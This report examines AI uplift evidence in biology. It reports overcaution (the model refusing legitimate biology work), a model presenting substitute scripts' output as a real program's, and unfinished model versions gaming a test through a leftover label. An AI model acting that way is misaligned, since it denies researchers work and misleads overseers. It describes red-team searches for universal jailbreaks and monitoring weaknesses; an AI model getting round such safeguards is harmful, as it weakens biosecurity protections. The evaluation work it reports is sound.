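### Should these studies aim for significance?

Romero-Severson and colleagues knew their study was too small to reach statistical significance, and they argue that uplift studies shouldn't seek it, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where people go wrong and how they use the model. They think regulators and developers don't currently need a single yes or no, and that a detailed record can suggest new safeguards. For example, the volunteers' confusion over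 equipment gave them the idea that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory machines. Such refusals would probably inconvenience honest students at least as much as criminals, but the idea is concrete, and a significance test would not have produced it.

They offer a rule of thumb for sizing a study based on how persistent the attacker is. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with AI should have at least 100 people, so that the study has a fair chance of catching a success that occurs 1% of the time. By this rule, a group of five would suit an attacker with a 20% chance of giving up after each failure.

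Describing how beginners worked with AI can't establish whether the AI made the difference. Beginners without AI also get confused, and without a large enough comparison group, researchers can't separate the model's effect from chance differences between the groups. OpenAI's framework also requires a yes-or-no answer, since its safeguards depend on whether a model has reached the High level. Luca Righetti, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in a 2026 METR post that randomized trials should take place about every six months. Companies could once point to biology tests on which models did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most of them, so these tests can no longer rule out danger.

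The two arguments are compatible. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves recommend one or more large experiments, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out where AI helps people. Developers could then turn the findings into cheaper tests for each new model. A large trial can record people's mistakes in detail and also measure the size of an effect, which ten people are too few to show. OpenAI's 2024 argument about the harm from missed dangers is a reason to act on weaker evidence than usual, but the small study's p-value of 0.52 is hardly evidence at all.

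### The trial with 153 novices

Righetti had helped run a trial of this kind at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including the AI summaries in search results, which brought the comparison closer to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's threshold.

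Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

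| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring a quantity of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial. Across all participants, none of the differences between people with and without AI was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded at growing cells with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner.

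The main result is imprecise. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that 153 participants were not enough. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group did better.

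The researchers fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They assumed that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one, but other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates.

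The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but the steps are not independent. The same people went on from one step to the next, so a group that got an early lead would tend to keep it. The trial is probably best read as evidence that mid-2025 models helped beginners somewhat, especially in getting started, and that very large effects are unlikely. It doesn't rule out a doubling, which could matter a good deal for a safety decision.

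#### Why the models helped so little

One common explanation is that laboratory skill is hard to put into words. The trial offers some support for this, because both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models also made outright mistakes, which a beginner would struggle to notice. They often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, the only one of the five on which the AI group did worse. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

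Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the think tank RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice, which makes the trial a poor guide to current models. If wrong answers were much of the problem in 2025, beginners might do considerably better now, but it would take another trial to find out, because they may lack the skill to follow accurate advice.

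Participants in the AI group could also have made better use of the models. Two in five never uploaded a picture. But heavy users did no better than light users at growing cells, so more use wouldn't necessarily have helped. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

#### The forecasts

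While the trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median prediction was that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

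The surprise changed their view of the danger only a little. Before the results, the median forecaster estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause a trillion dollars in damage. Afterwards, the median estimate was 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the forecasters put the risk at 0.7%, roughly double the estimate from before the results. They seem to think that laboratory skill matters, but that a beginner would face many other obstacles to causing an epidemic.

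### Who paid for the trial

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. That is nearly twice what OpenAI set aside for its whole cybersecurity grant fund in 2023, though METR points out that building a major set of biology test questions costs about as much. Righetti considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, since preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year.

Hong and colleagues thank three funders: the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, which works to prevent pandemics, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit supported by the AI industry. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists OpenAI as one of four founding members, along with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and shows OpenAI's head of national security policy on the board. So OpenAI probably paid for a small part of the trial indirectly, though the paper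 doesn't give the amount from each funder. Hong and colleagues also thank three OpenAI employees, along with staff from several other AI companies, for help designing and running the trial.

AI companies might welcome a finding that their models don't help people build viruses, so their influence on the study matters. According to the paper, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main outcome before they started, and the people who judged the samples didn't know which group each had come from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, but before learning who had used AI.

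The Frontier Model Forum announced in *Latest from the FMF* that an independent advisory board would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. The board included a representative from the Forum and another from Sentinel Bio, so two of the funders had a say in a decision that the Forum had called independent. There are good reasons to review biological findings before publication, and the board approved this release. But if a future trial found a large effect, a similar board would have a legitimate reason to withhold the results, and some of its members' organizations might also prefer to withhold them.

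Neither laboratory study was public when OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, in July 2025. The trial was still running, and participants didn't get access to GPT-5 until 7 August, when only about two weeks remained. OpenAI may have heard early results from Los Alamos, but ten participants were too few to show much about whether a model had reached the threshold. METR considers this a general problem because companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a trial takes months. It proposes releasing models on the basis of quick tests and tightening the safeguards later if a trial finds more danger than expected. This would not work for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't take them back.

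### GPT-5 as a designer of experiments

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab*, published in December 2025, the same month as the Los Alamos paper, describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard method for copying DNA in bacteria, trained scientists carried them out, and the results went back to the model for another round. The researchers used fixed prompts and did not steer the model toward particular ideas. The experiment did not involve novices or compare people with and without AI.

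The standard method joins pieces of DNA and then gets bacteria to take them up. GPT-5 proposed 44 variants of the first step over five rounds and 13 variants of the second in a single round. From the same amount of DNA, the best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard method.

Most of that improvement came from the less original of the two changes. A simple adjustment to the preparation of the bacteria improved the results about 36-fold, and OpenAI acknowledges that other researchers had reported a similar idea. The novel change, which uses two added proteins to join the DNA, improved them 2.6-fold. OpenAI doesn't expect it to replace the standard method for most purposes. The scientists measured each variant only once in the first screening, and many of the best ones did less well on retesting. The headline figure is more reliable because it comes from three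 repeat experiments, but it applies to one laboratory setup.

It's also hard to say how good GPT-5's performance was, because nobody asked human biologists to improve the same method with the same number of attempts. The experiment shows that GPT-5 can make useful suggestions to professionals, but not how much better they do with it than without it. Helping professionals is a different ability from the one in the High threshold for biology. A model could be excellent at improving a method for scientists who know how to carry it out but of little use to a beginner who can't tell whether the bacteria are alive.

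The experiment bears somewhat on the part of the Critical threshold about making a biological threat without human involvement. Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails built a robot that turns a written method into physical actions, and had it run both the original method and one of GPT-5's early improvements. The relative improvement was nearly the same for the robot (2.1-fold) as for the human scientists (2.4-fold). However, the robot grew only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies, and its builders had tuned it for this type of procedure. OpenAI said the results might have implications for biosecurity under the Preparedness Framework, but did not relate them to a particular threshold.

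In November 2026, OpenAI released a set of 100 routine laboratory problems in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The set tests how well AI agents interpret raw experimental data, including the messy results of failed experiments. OpenAI can run a test like this on every new model without recruiting anyone, which it could not do with an eight-week trial. But the test doesn't involve beginners, whose difficulties in using the models' advice were a large part of what the trial measured.

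## Capability tests and the decision to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, its evidence about the model's abilities in biology came mainly from question sets, a few simulated tasks, and the opinions of experts who had tried it.

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. It can search the web at length, operate a browser and run code, so a user can give it a whole task instead of asking one question at a time. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High, but would apply the High safeguards as a precaution. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had classified as High.

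OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High because it believed that several recent improvements that each looked minor could together take a model across the threshold. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was a little better.

### The question sets

Where it could, OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version of the model. It had trained this version not to refuse requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide the model's capabilities.

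| Test | How ChatGPT agent did | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the five stages of making a biological weapon, with questions by Gryphon Scientific | Above 20% at every stage | None given |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, some of them with images | No better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average person tested | 40% on average |
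| 108 laboratory methods with planted errors to find and fix | Best of the models, but below the experts | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the experts' consensus |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how, written with Gryphon Scientific | Above a very good expert, below the consensus | 63% for the 80th-percentile expert, 80% for the consensus |

These results show no jump in ability. They also show how hard it is to test a model that can browse the web, because it may find a posted answer instead of working it out. After removing more of these leaked answers, OpenAI reported a lower score for o3 on the laboratory methods than the 43% it published earlier. An attacker could use an answer whether the model reasoned its way to it or looked it up, but an answer that a novice could have found in ten minutes without the model shouldn't count for much as evidence of uplift.

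OpenAI published expert baselines for comparison but no score at which a model would count as High.

### What the outside experts thought of the model

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found the clearest sign of a new ability. Eight of its staff tried the helpful-only model and found it about as good as o3 at most tasks, but better at those that required finding and combining many sources. They gave it ten very hard questions whose answers were scattered across the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

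That comparison somewhat overstates the new model's advantage over o3. SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a different model of equal ability would probably have beaten o3 on them too. On 15 hard virology questions that SecureBio chose in a similar way, ChatGPT agent failed, as o3 had. Two further sets produced no useful comparison, because during the testing the model apparently stopped doing long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of thought.

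In SecureBio's simulated tasks, the model nearly always got a perfect score for designing DNA fragments, and it partly succeeded at a computer exercise about obtaining a pathogen despite existing controls. When it couldn't install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. Two SecureBio virologists who spent about ten hours with the model were more concerned by its ability to combine background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single answer.

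OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They rated its success at the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It did best on knowledge questions and less well on tasks with many steps. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate would still lack practical skill, and the model gave some wrong details that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Wrong advice was also a problem in the later trial with 153 novices. However, the experts saw a real threat from a persistent novice with resources.

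Another contractor, Signature Science, tested whether the model could help design new biological threats, the concern behind Critical capability. Its experts found that the model summarized the published literature well but offered little beyond existing resources, and they rated none of its conversations Critical.

So the people who knew most about the subject saw more benefit for trained researchers than for the novices in OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI partly accounted for this, because outside experts had led it to include a second danger in its threat model, in which a model helps an expert make a *known* threat. Neither of the framework's biology thresholds describes that case, since High is about novices and Critical is mostly about new threats, but OpenAI says it guarded against it before launch.

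### Attempts to get past the safeguards

As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to give only general answers about dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or an attack. Automated monitors checked conversations and blocked dangerous answers, and staff could ban users or, in extreme cases, report them to the police.

OpenAI reasoned that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, so one dangerous answer would matter less than a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on question after question. Most of the outside testing was a search for universal jailbreaks.

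| Tester | Work | Findings | Changes before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red teamers with relevant doctorates | Tried to extract material that matched the threat model | 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds | OpenAI fixed the problem or judged the material acceptable in all 16 cases |
| FAR.AI, an AI safety research group | 40 hours of attacks over two weeks | Three partial weaknesses, but more resistance than in comparable models | OpenAI doesn't say |
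| UK AISI | Four rounds of attacks, with inside information on the monitors | Seven universal attacks that worked on early versions | OpenAI patched all seven |
| CAISI, the US institute | Attacks on early prototypes | OpenAI reports no separate findings | OpenAI doesn't say |
| People without a biology background | Quizzes with and without the model | No large benefit from the model | None reported |

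AISI's work probably did the most to improve the product. It had seen the monitors' reasoning and the text of OpenAI's policy, so an ordinary attacker would have had a harder time finding the same seven attacks. But fixing seven attacks doesn't show how many remain, and AISI had yet to test the patched system when OpenAI published its account. FAR.AI warned that the defenses relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, which could become a single point of failure. OpenAI accepted that someone might find an unknown universal jailbreak after launch. It considered the risk small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, it could ban people who tried, and it expected to fix any that became public.

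To test its bans, OpenAI ran two days of the red teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, which flagged every active red teamer, and staff banned them. This shows that OpenAI could catch people who were attacking the model intensively, which is easier than catching someone who asks a few careful questions a week from several accounts.

The quizzes are the closest thing in the system card to a test of novices. Participants had an hour to write answers about producing anthrax or the plant toxin abrin. They took one quiz with search engines but no AI model and the other with ChatGPT agent available. The average abrin score was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it, and the average anthrax score was 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations. Judging from the margins of error it published, the true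 difference could be anywhere from about −3 to +15 percentage points for abrin and from −13 to +11 for anthrax.

Participants also used the ordinary product with its safeguards on. Their small gain could mean that the model couldn't help much or that it refused to help, so the quizzes are evidence about the product, not the model's capability. OpenAI also cited the quizzes as a reason to think that people couldn't piece together dangerous information from many harmless-looking questions. An hour is too short to test that, because the attacker in OpenAI's own threat model persists for weeks.

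#### The bounty

OpenAI invited applications for a further round of testing on the day of the launch. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. Testing began on 29 July, so the bounty could not have affected the release. OpenAI chose the participants and required them to keep their findings confidential.

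OpenAI offered the same prizes in the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), with the added condition that the prompt must not set off the moderation system. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the challenge to five questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private program and doubled the top prize to $50,000, without saying whether anyone had won it. OpenAI has good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, but publishing how many people tried and how many succeeded wouldn't help an attacker. Until OpenAI publishes those numbers, outsiders can't use the bounty as evidence that the safeguards are strong.

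### Which mistake would be worse?

OpenAI could be wrong in either direction. If ChatGPT agent was below High, the safeguards would block harmless questions and monitor innocent people unnecessarily. If it was above High and OpenAI left the safeguards off, someone might use it to cause a disaster. A month before the launch, OpenAI had rejected waiting to "see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection was enough.

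The choice depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, and L the average yearly loss from misuse if it is above and has no extra safeguards. Let r be the share of that loss the safeguards would prevent, and C their yearly cost in refused questions, monitoring and staff. The cost arises whether or not the model is dangerous, so precaution is worthwhile when

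$$p \times r \times L > C$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an attack would do $200 billion of damage, and an unprotected model above the threshold would add a 1-in-2,000 chance of such an attack each year. If the model is above the threshold, the average added loss is $100 million a year. If safeguards would prevent 80% of that loss and cost $10 million, they are worth having once the probability that the model is above the threshold passes 12.5%. At 5%, they would prevent an average of $4 million in losses, less than they cost. At 30%, they would prevent an average of $24 million.

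On these numbers, OpenAI should act even if it thinks the model is probably below the threshold. But changing the other assumptions can reverse that conclusion. If the added chance of an attack were 1 in 40,000, the safeguards would prevent at most $4 million in expected damage a year, and they would be a waste of money even if the model were certainly above the threshold. The same would be true if they cost more than $80 million, perhaps because they delayed the development of a vaccine. Even a very bad possible outcome justifies safeguards only if it is likely enough and the safeguards work.

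OpenAI published no estimates of these quantities for ChatGPT agent, but some of its test results are relevant to them. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor that made the final judgment caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI had tuned the system to catch more, accepting more false alarms. The model's own training led it to respond safely to 88% of the red teamers' hardest prompts. These figures suggest that the safeguards would prevent much misuse, though a determined attacker who learned from each refusal would succeed more often than the averages indicate.

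Treating the model as High also placed a fairly small burden on OpenAI. It didn't keep the product off the market, as a High grade with safeguards on would have done under the framework's first version. Much of the burden fell on biologists who got vaguer answers.

### Weak trial results and the decision

The trial with 153 novices couldn't rule out a large benefit. If OpenAI needed only a modest probability that the model was dangerous to treat it as High, the trial doesn't refute that decision.

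A trial could refute it by showing that any benefit was too small to matter. OpenAI would first have to say how large a benefit counts as "meaningful", since its definition of High contains no number. Suppose it chose a doubling of the success rate. The trial would then need a 95% confidence interval that lay entirely below two. If the model really made no difference, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of such a result would be about

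$$n = \frac{2(1-q)(1.96+0.84)^2}{q\,(\ln 2)^2}$$

where q is the success rate without AI. If 20% of beginners succeed unaided, this comes to about 130 people per group. If only 5% do, it comes to about 620, roughly eight times as many as the 2025 trial had. Easier tasks would make the trial cheaper, though they would say less about the hard parts of making a weapon.

The participants would also need the version of the model without refusals, enough practice to use it well, and tasks that covered the steps where real attackers get stuck. Even then, the result would apply only to that model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts. One of them complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. The federation advised policymakers not to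 assume that impressive answers translate into real-world ability, or that today's obstacles will last.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. To establish that the model is High, a trial would have to produce the opposite result, with even the low end of the confidence interval showing a benefit that OpenAI had agreed in advance was meaningful.

### Praise from NTI, and the objections

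The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, NTI consultant Nikki Teran approved of OpenAI's willingness to act without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers adopt similar openness and outside testing. She also asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how quickly OpenAI would notice a malicious user, and how it would vet researchers for fuller access.

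Teran treated it as a finding that making a weapon would take weeks or months of work with the model, and thought this made detection feasible. OpenAI made the claim more tentatively, based on a threat model that it said was sensitive to assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. If a capable person could get what they needed in a few sessions, banning them would come too late.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell where the threshold for High lies, which is the hardest objection to answer. ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3 on most tests, yet OpenAI had left o3 below High. Perhaps the new model's skill at searching made the difference, or perhaps o3 should have been treated as High too. Without a pass mark, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI made a careful judgment or just a convenient one. A company could use the same vagueness to keep calling a dangerous model "on the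 cusp" of High.

The vagueness probably did little harm in this case, because OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3 and many of its other models. For the same reason, the High label changed less in practice than the announcement suggested.

The problem is worse because OpenAI judges itself. Its own advisory group recommended the High treatment and then found the safeguards sufficient, based on an internal report that was released to the public only in summary. The framework also requires strong security to prevent theft of a High model, but OpenAI described its precautions in general terms and didn't say whether they met that standard. Outside testers found real faults, but OpenAI wrote the public account of their work.

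Researchers had the more practical complaint that the model was too cautious about safe biology, as it was in 25 of the expert red teamers' 179 submissions. OpenAI admitted that its policy leaned toward refusing too much, and it was still building the program that would give vetted scientists more detailed answers. Those scientists lost help before they could apply to get it back. Trusted access can reduce this problem without removing the safeguards for everyone else, so the problem is a better argument for launching the safeguards and the access program together than for leaving the safeguards off.

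### Later models

In August 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same classification with nearly the same explanation, including the admission that it lacked definitive evidence.

That month OpenAI also tried a different approach for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't monitor what people do with such models or prevent people from retraining them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained the models to be as dangerous as they could make them. The retrained models did very well on long written questions and unwritten laboratory know-how but fell far short of human experts on some other biology tasks. This kind of test estimates the worst case better than testing a model as released, though it still measures the model's answers and not what a beginner could do with them.

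A year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still used precautionary language. It said it was "treating" all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High in biology, and it used the same word for the versions it released in August 2026.

By then the outside evidence was stronger, and some of it no longer came through OpenAI. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on the largest of the three models, found that the model outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. SecureBio's scientists also judged that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgment. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods and published its own summary.

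The report included a result unfavorable to OpenAI. After the model's limited release, SecureBio found that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. At least on this test, the safeguards were more likely to let dangerous requests through than to block harmless ones. The figures are less useful for judging the effect on the researchers whom the safeguards are most likely to hinder, because their questions fall between the two groups.

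For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI supplied some of the missing pass marks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 156 troubleshooting questions that scientists wrote from laboratory methods they had used but never posted online. OpenAI took the score of the 80th-percentile expert, 36.4%, as a provisional sign of High capability, and Astra scored 48.4%. If OpenAI had applied that standard in 2025 to its questions on laboratory know-how, every model in the comparison would have passed, including those it left below High. The tests were different, so this doesn't prove that the earlier classifications were wrong, but it supports the complaint that nobody knew what the threshold for High was.

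OpenAI also set provisional marks for Critical capability and chose proxy tasks with unpublished experimental data, so that models couldn't look up the answers.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Provisional Critical mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations change the activity of a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
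| Predicting how well harmless stand-ins for bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | Not given | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra's figure in the last three rows is the better score of the two versions OpenAI tested. Astra fell short of every mark, and on the first task it did no better than its predecessor. The marks are rough. OpenAI said they were difficult to set and drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of them. It also retired an older test after finding that some unfinished versions of the model had used a label left in the test's software to infer how many answers were correct.

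OpenAI kept its High safeguards in biology for Astra and began preparing for a model that might reach Critical. Astra's troubleshooting score and SecureBio's findings on expert help make it more likely that the precaution was right, especially if people who already have some training are the greater danger. But they don't show that a novice would get further toward a weapon with a model's help, which OpenAI said in July 2025 it couldn't establish.

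OpenAI did make that change in cybersecurity for Astra, less than a month after saying it could not rule out Critical capability. Its staff could let Astra attack real, well-protected software under supervision and see whether the attacks worked. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test in biology. The closest is trials in which novices attempt harmless tasks, and both laboratory studies so far used models from 2025 or earlier.

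## Announcements and meetings on biodefense, and what followed them

On 18 June 2025, a month before it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published a post on biological threats. Most of it was about safeguards for its own models, but the last part announced a biodefense summit and made broader statements about public defenses, start-ups and access for scientists.

OpenAI gave a date only for the summit. It wrote that it was "developing" rules for giving vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful" models. It also wrote that the public and private sectors "should work together" on DNA screening and outbreak detection, but that is an opinion about what everyone should do and commits OpenAI to almost nothing. Finally, it committed to being "actively involved" in helping founders build biosecurity start-ups.

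| What OpenAI said in June 2025 | What followed by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| It would host a biodefense summit in July. | The summit took place, but almost nothing about it is public. |
| It was developing rules to give vetted institutions its most helpful models. | It introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology, in April 2026, and offered it free to biodefense projects from May. |
| Governments and companies should strengthen the screening of DNA orders. | It gave free model access to two developers of screening tools, and its chief executive signed a letter calling for mandatory screening. |
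| They should build better systems for detecting new pathogens early. | The OpenAI Foundation, a separate nonprofit, gave $17.2 million to SecureBio's detection work. The company promised credits to a British laboratory that will start with early detection and countermeasures. |
| They should harden infrastructure against biological threats. | Projects on ways to limit infection without drugs can apply for free model access. |
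| It would be actively involved in accelerating biosecurity start-ups. | It invested in Red Queen Bio and Valthos. |

### The July summit

OpenAI planned to invite "a select group of government researchers and NGOs" to discuss dual-use risks, share progress, and explore how its models could speed up research. It also hoped to build closer ties with the US and allied governments.

Teran confirms that the summit happened. She writes for NTI that government researchers and nonprofits explored biodefense uses of OpenAI's models, with "some exploration" of ways to reduce dual-use risks. OpenAI's announcement had listed those risks first, so the meeting may have been more about uses than risks, but two short descriptions don't establish that. Teran doesn't say she attended, and her wording is close enough to the announcement's that she may have relied on it.

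A brief search found no exact date, guest list, agenda or summary for the summit, and no statement from anyone who was there. In May 2026, OpenAI listed its earlier biosecurity partnerships, naming Los Alamos, the American and British AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. It didn't mention the summit there or in the action plan it published the following week.

It makes sense to hold such a meeting in private, because officials speak more freely and some details of biological threats shouldn't be public. But the Federation of American Scientists published a summary of its own June 2025 meeting on a similar subject, so it's possible to report on these discussions safely. Even a list of the organizations that attended would let outsiders check whether those organizations later received access or money from OpenAI. If they did, that would be some evidence that the summit had an effect.

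### Access for vetted institutions

OpenAI most clearly fulfilled its promise on access ten months later with GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for research in biology and drug discovery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*, it reasons about molecules, proteins, genes and disease better than OpenAI's general models.

On 29 May 2026, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense, a program that gives defenders access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, developers of defensive tools anywhere in the world can apply for free use of the model and help launching their product. Selected American and allied government bodies can also request access for approved public health and biodefense work. The application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, invites proposals on subjects such as modeling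 epidemics, watching for outbreaks and developing vaccines or drugs. Applicants may have a working tool or still be building one.

Several of the first users had announced what they would do with it:

- Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software for screening DNA orders, would test the model as part of a system that writes detailed threat assessments.
- SecureDNA would also use it for DNA screening.
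- Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was examining how AI could help its scientists interpret data and choose better candidates for treatments. It combines this with supercomputer simulations and laboratory tests.
- The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to build the model into a system for engineering proteins, so that it could screen mutant enzymes faster.
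- CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, would use it in its effort to produce vaccines against new threats within 100 days. OpenAI said this included the Ebola outbreak then under way.

The biologists who had complained about vague answers since 2025 are a much larger group than the researchers the program is meant for. A university team can apply if its project has a clear public benefit, but the program is for work on biodefense and pandemic preparedness, so someone studying an ordinary plant virus may not qualify. At launch, OpenAI didn't say how many institutions it would admit, how long vetting would take, or which questions GPT-Rosalind would answer that its public models would refuse.

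OpenAI followed the launch with its biodefense action plan on 4 June. The plan has five parts: access for defenders, faster development of vaccines and treatments, early warning, better diagnosis and response, and measurement of what AI contributes. It rules out using the models for dangerous gain-of-function research, as defined in a US executive order. Such research involves experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread.

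OpenAI asks readers to judge its work by outcomes such as faster scientific response and earlier warning, and wants measurements that "distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress". These standards are sensible, but the plan contains no budget, deadline or numerical target, and much of it describes what governments could do, such as paying for places to test new tools and for vaccine manufacturing capacity. It would therefore be hard to say in two years whether OpenAI had carried out the plan.

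### DNA orders and early warnings

Researchers can order custom DNA from companies. To keep dangerous material from the wrong people, many of these companies check who the customer is and compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Someone could use AI to design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence, which this comparison might miss. Fourth Eon therefore tries to predict what a sequence would do, instead of only checking what it resembles.

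OpenAI's sponsorship helps only companies that want to screen their orders, and an attacker would presumably choose one that doesn't screen. A legal requirement would deal with that problem. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, signed an open letter asking Congress to impose one that session and to require companies to keep records, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from groups working on catastrophic biological risks. Staff of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, helped organize the letter.

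By November 2026, the US had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts had given them "tempered praise", according to a Science article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The letter may have helped, but OpenAI's 2025 post had already referred to an executive order on the subject, so the government was probably moving toward such rules anyway. The philanthropic fund Sentinel Bio also supports Fourth Eon, so it would be hard to give OpenAI sole credit if the company's software succeeds.

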